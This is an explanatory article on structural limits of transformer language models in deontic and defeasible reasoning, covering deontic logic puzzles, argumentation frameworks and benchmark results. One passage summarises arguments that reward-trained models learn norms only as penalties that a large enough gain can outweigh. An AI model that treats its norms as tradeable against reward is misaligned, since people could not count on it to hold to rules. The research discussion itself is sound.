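# Structural limits of current AI architectures in normative and logical reasoning

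## What is claimed, and what counts as a structural limit

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and professionals now consult them in law and medicine, where a good answer often depends on what a set of rules requires. In these fields, the models still overlook exceptions, apply rules that stronger rules override, and make mistakes on unusual combinations of facts. Some researchers hold that such errors follow from the models' design, so that no further training could remove them. Others blame the training data or the way people word their questions.

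A structural limit is a bound on what a model can do, given its design and the number of computing steps it may take, whatever values training gives its parameters. Identifying such limits matters in practice because more training data can fix an error caused by too little data, but not one caused by a structural limit.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Almost every current model is a transformer, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages.

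The layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions. It computes a query vector qᵢ at position i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ at every position j from the start of the text through i. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the value vectors. The word "flood" early in a question can therefore affect the calculation at its last word. A small position-wise network then applies the same calculation to each position separately.

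After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one. This run through the layers is called a single pass, and it produces one token. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again.

The architecture determines the form of these calculations, and the model's weights are the numbers used in them. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. The number of layers is also fixed, so in a single pass an easy question goes through as many successive stages as a hard one. Many of the mathematical limits on transformers result from this fixed number of stages.

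Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that this simple exercise also enables a model to learn new tasks from a few examples in its input. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The model learns to reproduce good answers selected by its developers. It also undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics, a program can score an answer by checking whether it is correct. For conduct and tone, human raters commonly rank answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences as a single number.

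A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the model, and later passes can build on it, so the model can carry out more successive steps than its layers alone allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that work this way have become mainstream since January 2025, and their results depend in part on how much computing they are allowed to use for an answer.

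### The claim under test

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) makes one of the strongest forms of the logical claim. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet the same model correctly explained how to compare decimals, and got this comparison right when using it as a teaching example. Zhang argues that position-wise networks can only approximate exact symbolic operations, and that training on next-token prediction does nothing to connect the procedure a model can describe with the one it carries out. Zhang also finds this gap in logical inference, and calls it "not a limitation of scale, training data, or prompting techniques".

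That analysis leaves out external tools and explicit reasoning steps. Zhang thought it likely that reasoning models face similar constraints, but left the test to future work. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later evidence counts against the broad claim that AI systems lack logical inference in general. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. However such a system works internally, it does not lack logical inference in general. This result is still compatible with the narrower claim that particular kinds of case remain out of reach.

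The normative version of the claim concerns optimization. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system governed by norms must treat some acts as ruled out, whatever there is to gain from them. Reinforcement learning from human ratings combines accuracy, politeness, safety and all other values into one score, so a loss on any of them can be offset by a gain on another. Sarma calls this a formal constraint of optimization, not a training bug that can be fixed. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly argues that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Neither argument depends on attention or the number of layers. If they are sound, they apply to any system that learns its conduct this way, and a model could give the right verdict on every case in a rulebook and still fail to meet Sarma's requirement.

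The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reserves the label "fundamental" for failures that are usually intrinsic to the architecture. Yet it attributes the biases under that label to the pretraining text, the rule that each position attends only to earlier ones, and the preferences of human raters. Of these, only the attention rule is part of the architecture. A more precise claim worth testing is that, for some normative cases and some rare logical ones, no training data would bring a current architecture to the right answer.

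### An older dispute about neural networks

The debate over structural limits began well before the transformer. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks are the wrong kind of theory of the mind. They observed that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker never does. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts, and that a mind that can assemble the parts one way can also assemble them the other way. A system that computes over symbols has this property by default. A neural network may have it, but nothing in the network's design requires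 it. In reasoning about rules, a lack of systematicity would mean handling "the first rule beats the second" but stumbling when the second beats the first.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematic behavior. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, so they did not claim that networks can never behave systematically. According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics mostly replied either that specialized networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, or that people are less systematic than they supposed.

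The best-known recent reply is *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small puzzles, each with its own invented language in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network received a few worked examples and then had to interpret a new combination of words. On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the exactly correct output 80.7% of the time, while the most systematic trained network scored 100% with its best responses.

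Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, took a version of that network trained on strictly correct answers and tested it on 100 randomly generated queries in the same kind of language. It answered 51 correctly under every pairing of words and colours, and got 25 wrong under every pairing. Its training had included rules that repeat a circle two to eight times, but it could not learn a rule that repeats it once or nine times. They add that even good performance would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, which was to explain why we find only systematic minds. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation.

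Behaviour is the test for errors in applying rules. On that test, the exchange shows that the network's skill closely followed its training data, which is a serious weakness. It does not rule out better weights for the same transformer. The network was also small and trained only on these puzzles. Griffiths and colleagues write that a gap between large language models and people remains and is "smaller than ever before".

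### A small case

Four rules for a public park are enough to make the possible causes of an error concrete.

- R1: No vehicle may enter the park.
- R2: An ambulance on an emergency call may enter. This beats R1.
- R3: No vehicle may enter during a flood. This beats R2.
- R4: An ambulance on an emergency call may enter during a flood if a warden escorts it. This beats R3.

For an ambulance, three facts settle the matter.

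| Emergency call? | Flood? | Warden escort? | May the ambulance enter? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | R1 |
| No | No | Yes | No | R1 |
| No | Yes | No | No | R1 and R3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | R1 and R3 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | R2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | R2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | R3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | R4 |

The ambulance may enter only if there is an emergency and either no flood or a warden to escort it. The verdict can change more than once as facts come in. An emergency permits entry, a flood then forbids it, and a warden's escort permits it again. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new facts or stronger rules can overturn its conclusions. The case in the last row is also one that few texts would ever describe.

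### Four explanations of a wrong answer

Suppose a model gets that last row wrong and keeps the ambulance out. The cause may be a limit in expressivity, meaning the range of functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. If so, no setting could have produced the right answer. This is unlikely for the park, since the problem has only eight rows and a very small network could store them. Expressivity becomes a more plausible explanation when the list of rules and facts grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The known bounds, which come from circuit complexity theory, concern this kind of growth.

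It may also be that good weights exist but training did not find them. Learnability is whether training on a given kind and amount of data arrives at weights that compute the function. If the training text is full of closed roads and flood warnings but has no escorted ambulances, weights that amount to "flood, so no entry" fit everything the model has seen. That is a fault in the data, but learning can also fail for reasons closer to the architecture. The standard example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that transformers can represent parity yet fail to learn it in practice. They prove that the weights that compute parity occupy a region of zero volume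 among all possible weights, so a random starting point will almost surely miss it, and their experiments suggest that training does not undo this bias. For long enough inputs, the same proof applies even to a function that merely reports the first digit, which shows how much such theorems depend on input length.

So an architecture can cause an error without having a structural limit in the strict sense. This is easy to overlook because, as Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, many studies examine which tasks transformers can express but few examine which they can learn. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that even a fairly realistic proof that a transformer can do something may overestimate what training will achieve.

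A model may also have an ability and not apply it. In such a failure of use, the model errs on a task that it can do with a different prompt, more steps or tools. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe this using psychologists' distinction between competence and performance. In one of their examples, people beat language models at deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Another example is an experimental model that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks and jars, and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after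 more rounds it favoured the correct "glow sticks", although its weights had not changed.

Whether an error reflects a structural limit or a failure of use can therefore depend on how many steps the model is allowed. A model might be unable to work through a long chain of rules in any single pass, yet do so easily once it writes out which rule overrides which. The error then shows a structural limit on single passes, but for the model as people use it, the error is a failure of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that success on a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failure does not prove its absence.

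Finally, the question may have no agreed answer. Without the words "This beats R3" in R4, one rule lets the escorted ambulance in, another keeps it out, and nothing determines which takes priority. Some readers will follow the more specific rule and others the stricter one. Published tests have the same problem. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scores models against a chosen set of valid inferences about obligation and permission, but acknowledges that the logic of these notions is still an open research question and that another framework could give a different picture. Where competent people disagree about the verdict, a "wrong" answer is one that differs from the test writer's, and neither better data nor a new architecture would remove that disagreement.

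## Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic studies reasoning about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Logicians write OA for "it is obligatory that A" and PA for "it is permissible that A", where A can be any statement, such as "the ambulance enters the park". The two operators are duals. An act is permissible exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so PA is equivalent to ¬O¬A, where ¬ means "not". "A is forbidden" is written O¬A, or equivalently ¬PA. The position of the negation matters, because ¬OA means that the ambulance doesn't have to enter the park, while O¬A means that it must not.

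Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, interprets the operators through possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any given world, a world is acceptable if everyone in it does what they ought to do. OA is true if A holds in every acceptable world, and PA is true if A holds in at least one. The logic also requires that there always be at least one acceptable world, a condition called seriality. Obligation then implies permission, since whatever holds in every acceptable world also holds in at least one. Seriality also rules out conflicting duties, because if OA and O¬A were both true, A would have to be both true and false in the same acceptable world.

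### Three puzzles

Ross's paradox, named after the legal philosopher Alf Ross, is the inference from OA to O(A ∨ B), where ∨ means "or". For example, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it". The inference holds because you post the letter in every acceptable world, so "you post it or burn it" is also true in every acceptable world. Most people would reject the conclusion because it sounds as if burning the letter would satisfy the obligation. A defender of the logic can reply that burning is still forbidden, since the acceptable worlds have not changed, and that the conclusion is merely weak and misleading. Someone who thinks a statement of obligation should specify how people may comply will want a different logic.

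Standard deontic logic is too strict about free choice permission. People told "you may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake. In symbols, they infer PA from P(A ∨ B). The logic does not allow this step, because if you eat fruit in some acceptable world and cake in none, "cake or fruit" is permissible but cake is not. Adding the step as a rule would make everything permissible once anything is, because the logic already allows the inference from PA to P(A ∨ B). "You may have cake" would imply "you may have cake or burn down the kitchen", which would imply "you may burn down the kitchen". Linguists and logicians have proposed several solutions, but *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) notes that there is no consensus on any of them.

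The third puzzle, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, concerns duties that arise once someone has broken another duty. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If Jones goes, he ought to tell them to expect him.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. In fact, Jones stays at home.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", sentence 1 is Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. Each of the conditional sentences has two possible translations, depending on whether the obligation covers the whole conditional or only its second half. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) checked all four combinations by computer in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*.

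| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The sentences contradict one another |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies |

In the first row, Jones goes in every acceptable world and tells his neighbours whenever he goes, so Ot is true. But he does not actually go, so O¬t is also true, and seriality rules out both being true. The redundancies arise because a classical "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Since Jones stays at home, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" and "if he goes, he ought to rob them" are both automatically true.

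One repair is a two-place operator, O(t | g), for "t is obligatory given g". One family of these logics ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(t | g) is true when t holds in the best worlds where g holds. Sentence 3 then concerns only the best worlds in which Jones stays at home, so it no longer clashes with sentence 2. Other logicians separate the duties by time, but *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points to versions of the puzzle that this does not resolve. Suppose there ought to be no dog, there ought to be no warning sign if there is no dog, and there ought to be a sign if there is a dog, with all of these duties applying at the same moment.

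The repairs also conflict with one another. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a manager who has not reviewed the budget ought not to submit it, and the duty to review it holds only when no facts are assumed. Under the ranking of worlds, by contrast, the original duty stays in force after someone has broken it. A test question about whether the manager still has that duty has no correct answer until the tester picks a logic. Such questions come up in practice, because statutes contain many duties that apply when another duty is broken. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites one from the EU's AI Act. If an organisation that assesses AI systems fails in its obligations, the supervising authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the organisation's designation.

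### What an older benchmark measured

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2025) tested models on many of these inferences. In the first task, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a single premise. This task has 640 problems about obligation and permission and 480 about knowledge and possibility, where "must" means "it is certain that" and "may" means "it might be that". A second task uses two premises and has 480 problems of each kind. The researchers gave the problems to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-4, all now old. They used three styles of prompt: the question alone, the question preceded by a solved example of each inference pattern, and the question with an instruction to think step by step.

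GPT-4o did best. These are its accuracies on the single-premise problems about norms, with four of the eleven patterns shown separately.

| Inference | Label | Bare question | Solved examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permissible | Valid | 56.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| Not permissible, so not obligatory | Valid | 100% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Not permissible, so obligatory not to | Valid | 71.7% | 90.0% | 31.7% |
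| Ross's inference | Invalid | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |
| All 640 problems | | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |

The first two rows are contrapositives. If obligation implies permission, then whatever is not permissible is not obligatory. Yet when given only the question, GPT-4o accepted the second form every time and the first little more than half the time, which looks like a serious inconsistency.

But the wording of the problems explains part of this. In one problem, models must decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" makes the matter optional. The benchmark counts this as an error because it treats "can choose to" as a statement of permission. Most English speakers would agree with GPT-4o. Having a choice means that both doing and not doing something are permissible, which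 contradicts the premise. In a similar problem about following the rules of a game, all five models gave the answer marked wrong, even with solved examples in the prompt.

"Can choose to" is only one of the benchmark's five phrases for permission. If all five are equally common, it can account for at most 20 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-4o lost on this inference. But the other phrases have a milder version of the same problem. "You may take the train" normally suggests that you are also free not to take it, and in a later test Ozeki and colleagues label that inference as acceptable in everyday reasoning. Someone could then go from "you must take the train" to "you may take the train", and from there to "you are free not to take it", if they accepted both steps without qualification. A consistent reader has to reject the second step if "may" means "at least permissible", and the first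 if it means "optional".

The choice of standard also affects the overall score. GPT-4o's accuracies on the individual patterns imply that it got 101 of 640 problems wrong when given only the question. Of these errors, 56 were on Ross's inference and two free choice patterns, where the benchmark's labels follow ordinary judgment and standard deontic logic gives the opposite answer. All 56 errors disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. One example involved a letter that someone must mail or burn, and its answer was that the conclusion does not follow, which indicated the standard to use. Without these three patterns, GPT-4o's score when given only the question rises to 90.6%, close to its 93.8% on the matching problems about knowledge and possibility.

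Solved examples did not help every model. They took the larger Llama model from 78.8% to 94.1%, but Phi-4 slipped from 82.5% to 80.9%.

Some of the mistakes were real, however. "You are not permitted to litter, so it is mandatory not to litter" follows from the duality of permission and obligation, and is valid on any ordinary reading. GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of these inferences when asked directly, and about two thirds when it reasoned step by step. Solved examples raised its accuracy to 90%, so the model already had the ability to make the inference, and most of its errors came from not applying it.

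GPT-4o also did worse with negation in the two-premise task. From "all first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is a first-year student", it always inferred that Mia must submit assignments. But when the premises were the same rule and "Mia is not required to submit assignments", it accepted only 66.7% of inferences to the conclusion that Mia is not a first-year student. That inference is valid if the rule has no exceptions, but a cautious reader might suspect that Mia is a first-year student with a medical exemption.

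GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on the content of the problems. It scored 94.0% on problems that agreed with common sense and 72.3% on those that contradicted it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Part of this gap arises because the test has no common-sense version of Ross's inference. Without that inference, the scores are 94% and 77%, which is still a large gap. Psychologists find the same tendency in people, who accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe.

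### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, do much better when logic and ordinary judgment agree. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle from psychology. The task presents a rule and four cards, each with one fact showing and another on the back. For the rule "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the cards might show blood, no blood, gloves and no gloves. The right cards to turn over are "blood" and "no gloves", because only they can reveal a violation. Fewer than one person in ten picks the right pair when the cards show abstract letters and numbers, but people do much better when the rule states a duty.

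On 80 problems with rules of this kind, two open-weight reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored between 98.8% and 100%. Models not trained for reasoning scored between 17.5% and 77.5% when given only the question. Every model did better on rules about duties than on arbitrary descriptive rules. The weaker models often picked the cards that matched words in the rule and overlooked any "not", as people also do.

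When logic and ordinary judgment disagree, reasoning models usually give the logical answer. Ozeki and colleagues tested four of them on 200 problems covering ten patterns of inference. All four scored 100% on the patterns where logic and ordinary judgment agree. They gave the everyday answer 12.5% of the time on Ross's inference and 36.3% on free choice permission. Models without reasoning training, prompted to think step by step, gave the everyday answer 50% and 80% of the time, respectively. The "everyday" labels come from the logic and linguistics literature, not a large survey, so they are a rough guide to what people would say.

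The experiment suggests that the preference for formal logic comes mostly from post-training, and this preference is not a lack of logical ability. Two of the models are versions of Qwen3 with the same architecture and pretrained base, but only one was trained for reasoning. On the patterns that are formally valid but sound wrong, the ordinary version, thinking step by step, gave the everyday answer 66.7% of the time, while the reasoning version did so 2.5% of the time. Most of this difference must come from post-training, which relies heavily on mathematics and science problems.

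Telling a model which standard to use also helped, though unevenly. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer to 97.2% of the problems on which the standards disagree. When the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, the model's share of everyday answers rose from 8.9% to only 48.9%. The share for the reasoning version of Qwen3 rose more, from 27.5% to 75.6%. These are fairly small open-weight models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so those systems may not have the same difficulty giving everyday answers when asked to.

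### The pull of the word "must"

The puzzles test what follows from a duty. A model also has to recognise which sentences state one, and single words can strongly affect its judgement. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday statements such as "I play with the boy's cars" and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o classified 2% of the statements as deontic without these words and 98% with them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share rose from 1% to 86%.

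People are sensitive to the same words, but less so. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how far such sentences implied an obligation, with 5 as the top score. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o made the reverse error with sentences that describe someone doing their job, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. Even without a keyword, people rated these sentences 3.11, while GPT-4o rated them 0.30.

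Asking the models whether a sentence is "deontic" makes the bias look worse than it is, because the term partly describes wording, and a linguist might well apply it to "I must play with the boy's cars". When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the keywords. The remaining models still answered yes more often when a keyword was present, so the choice of question does not explain all of the bias.

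The keywords also had little influence on a harder task. The researchers wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the day of a promised volunteer shift, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" made only small differences, in no consistent direction.

To reduce this bias, they put four labelled examples in the prompt, two of real obligations and two of sentences that merely sound like them, and asked the model to explain its reasoning. The examples alone cut the average share of everyday sentences that six models judged obligatory from 88% to 41%, and adding the request for reasoning cut it to 28%. Recognition of real obligations stayed at 95%. GPT-4o's share of misjudged everyday sentences fell from 62% to 8%, although Qwen-7B still misjudged 47%. The architecture did not change, so GPT-4o's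 bias, at least, was largely due to how the model was prompted.

Park and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training models to follow instructions, which are full of "must" and "should". Models' own word choices also seem to reflect their training text. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI writing and found that models use "should" and "have to" less than people do, but match or exceed them on more formal words such as "must" and "cannot". A further test on eleven models confirmed that they underuse the language of obligation overall. Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal, edited prose that dominates training data.

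### Duties inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's internal activity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the vectors in a model's layers. Each trained probe yields a direction in the space of those vectors. Working with three small open models from the OLMo family, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each of the moral themes in a well-known psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

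The six directions were distinct but related. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The direction for a dilemma overlapped with those of its two themes 2.7 times as much as with a mismatched pair, but most of it was independent of both. The models therefore have more than one signal for "this is about morality". However, each theme's probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, and a probe can find information that the model never uses in its answers.

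*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined Google's small Gemma 3 model with a tool that splits a layer's activity into many features. One feature responded to a stated purpose followed by "must", "need" or "should", as in advice about what to wear to cross difficult terrain safely. In such advice, "must" means that something is needed to reach a goal, not that anyone has a duty to do it, so the feature seems to track wording rather than obligation.

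Neither study tested whether a model represents "not obliged to" differently from "obliged not to". It is therefore unknown whether mistakes like the one about littering begin in the model's representation of the rule or in the later steps that turn it into an answer.

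## Exceptions, priorities and conflicting rules

Standard deontic logic, like mathematical reasoning, is monotonic, meaning that if φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further premises. Defeasible reasoning is not monotonic, because new information can overturn a conclusion. In the park example, learning of a flood overturns the permission that R2 gives an ambulance.

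Such reasoning relies on default rules, which have the form "if A, then normally B". R1 is one: a vehicle normally may not enter the park. A default rule supports its conclusion only until something defeats the argument. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, use a standard framework with three kinds of attack:

- Rebutting an argument means arguing for the opposite conclusion. R3 rebuts R2, because a flood is a reason to keep the ambulance out.
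- Undercutting an argument means attacking the step from its premises to its conclusion. A notice that R3 does not apply to escorted vehicles would undercut R3. It would not permit anything by itself, so an escorted delivery van would escape R3 but R1 would still keep it out.
- Undermining an argument means denying one of its premises, for example by showing that the water has gone down and there is no flood.

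When two arguments rebut each other, a priority order over the rules can settle the conflict, because only the attack from the higher-ranked rule succeeds. The order is transitive, so if R4 outranks R3, R3 outranks R2 and R2 outranks R1, then R4 also outranks R1.

### Working out which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a general way to determine which arguments survive when many of them attack one another. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow from a to b means that a successfully attacks b. Which arguments survive depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on their content.

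*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) formally defines the procedure, which accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats with those that remain. A set of arguments S defends an argument a if, for every b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. D(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The procedure starts with the empty set, E₀, and computes Eₖ₊₁ = D(Eₖ) until the set stops growing. The empty set defends only the arguments that have no attackers, so the procedure accepts these first.

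The final set is the grounded extension, and any argument the procedure neither accepts nor rejects is undecided. Dung intended the grounded extension to contain what a maximally sceptical reasoner should accept. It always exists, and no two arguments in it attack each other, as *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) explains.

Suppose an ambulance is on an emergency call during a flood. Arguments a1 to a4 rest on R1 to R4 respectively, and a4 exists only if a warden escorts the ambulance.

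| | No escort | Escort |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | a3 on a2, a2 on a1 | a4 on a3, a4 on a1, a3 on a2, a2 on a1 |
| Round 1 | Accept a3, reject a2 | Accept a4, reject a3 and a1 |
| Round 2 | Accept a1 | Accept a2 |
| Round 3 | No change | No change |
| May the ambulance enter? | No | Yes |

Without an escort, the flood rule defeats the permission in R2. With an escort, R4 defeats the flood rule, and the permission applies again because no other rule defeats it. Logicians call this reinstatement. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a long chain of exceptions takes many steps, which could be a problem for a network with a fixed number of layers.

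If R4 did not include the words "This beats R3", a3 and a4 would attack each other, and so would a1 and a4. Every argument would then have an attacker, so the procedure would accept none of them. By this standard, a model that answered "the rules do not settle this" would be correct.

### Short inferences from default rules

People often state default rules as generics, general sentences such as "birds fly" that stay true even though penguins don't fly. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 inference patterns, many of them standard test cases for theories of default reasoning. In the simplest pattern, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support "Tweety flies". In the Nixon diamond, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist.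 The park has the same problem if R3 and R4 are unranked. In the penguin pattern, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds because it is more specific. Other patterns include an irrelevant exception. Given "heavy blocks are on the table" and two heavy blocks, A and B, finding A somewhere else is no reason to doubt that B is on the table.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken wrote or edited 20 questions for each pattern, plus a matching set about invented kinds such as "zarpies". They tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024. On 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%, while ten models scored near or well below the 50% expected from guessing.

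The models had to answer with one word, "yes" or "no", so each answer came from a single forward pass, which is evidently enough for default arguments with a handful of premises. Their answers about invented kinds were also similar to their answers about familiar ones, with an average correlation of 0.95, so they were not simply recalling facts about birds. Their training data may still have included the argument patterns, since most come from well-known published problems.

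Asking for a chain of thought usually made the answers worse. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without one, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points. Two versions of Llama 2 and one Yi model lost between 33 and 42 points each, more than half of the total loss. The other 15 lost an average of 5.6 points, although four of them improved, including an early version of GPT-4o that rose from 78.2% to 95.7%.

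To find out why, Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers. In some, the model treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", so that any exception refuted it. In others, it required a deductive proof, or rejected a generic because too few cases seemed to fit it. Sometimes each step was reasonable but the conclusion contradicted the steps. Most of these errors come from applying a stricter standard than the question called for, much as the reasoning models in Ozeki and colleagues' experiment favored formal logic over everyday judgment. Where a model had answered correctly in a single pass but erred with a chain of thought, it failed to use an ability it had.

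Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models whether the conclusions "deductively follow". "Tweety flies" does not deductively follow from "birds fly", since Tweety may be an exception, but it does follow from "all birds fly". On arguments of this form, the 28 models averaged 80.5% when the question was about defeasible inference and 74.8% when the premise said "all". They averaged 25.1% when the right answer was that the conclusion did not deductively follow. Kirkpatrick and Sterken think these results suggest "fundamental limitations" in how models understand such sentences. But as they point out, a model that answers "yes" to any plausible argument would show the same pattern, and the averages include the ten weak models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested no reasoning models.

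### Evidence against an earlier answer

Those tests present all the facts at once, but in a conversation facts arrive one by one, and a model may have to take back something it has already said. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with 900 generated conversations containing 18,390 questions. Each conversation gives general rules about things with invented names, such as "Zibber", and then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to say whether a particular thing has a particular property, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program works out the correct answer from the rules.

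In a third of the conversations, the rules form a chain, such as "heavy things are generally downstairs, and things that are downstairs are generally dusty". In the rest, a property passes down a hierarchy of classes until an exception blocks it.

The researchers tested nine models, including Qwen3-32B both with and without a long chain of thought. When a model had just answered "yes", they compared its accuracy after evidence that supported that answer with its accuracy after evidence that defeated it. These are the results for five of the models.

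| Model | Chains: supporting | Chains: defeating | Hierarchies: supporting | Hierarchies: defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 89.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |

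Nearly all the models did worse with evidence that defeats a conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to resist evidence against one's beliefs.

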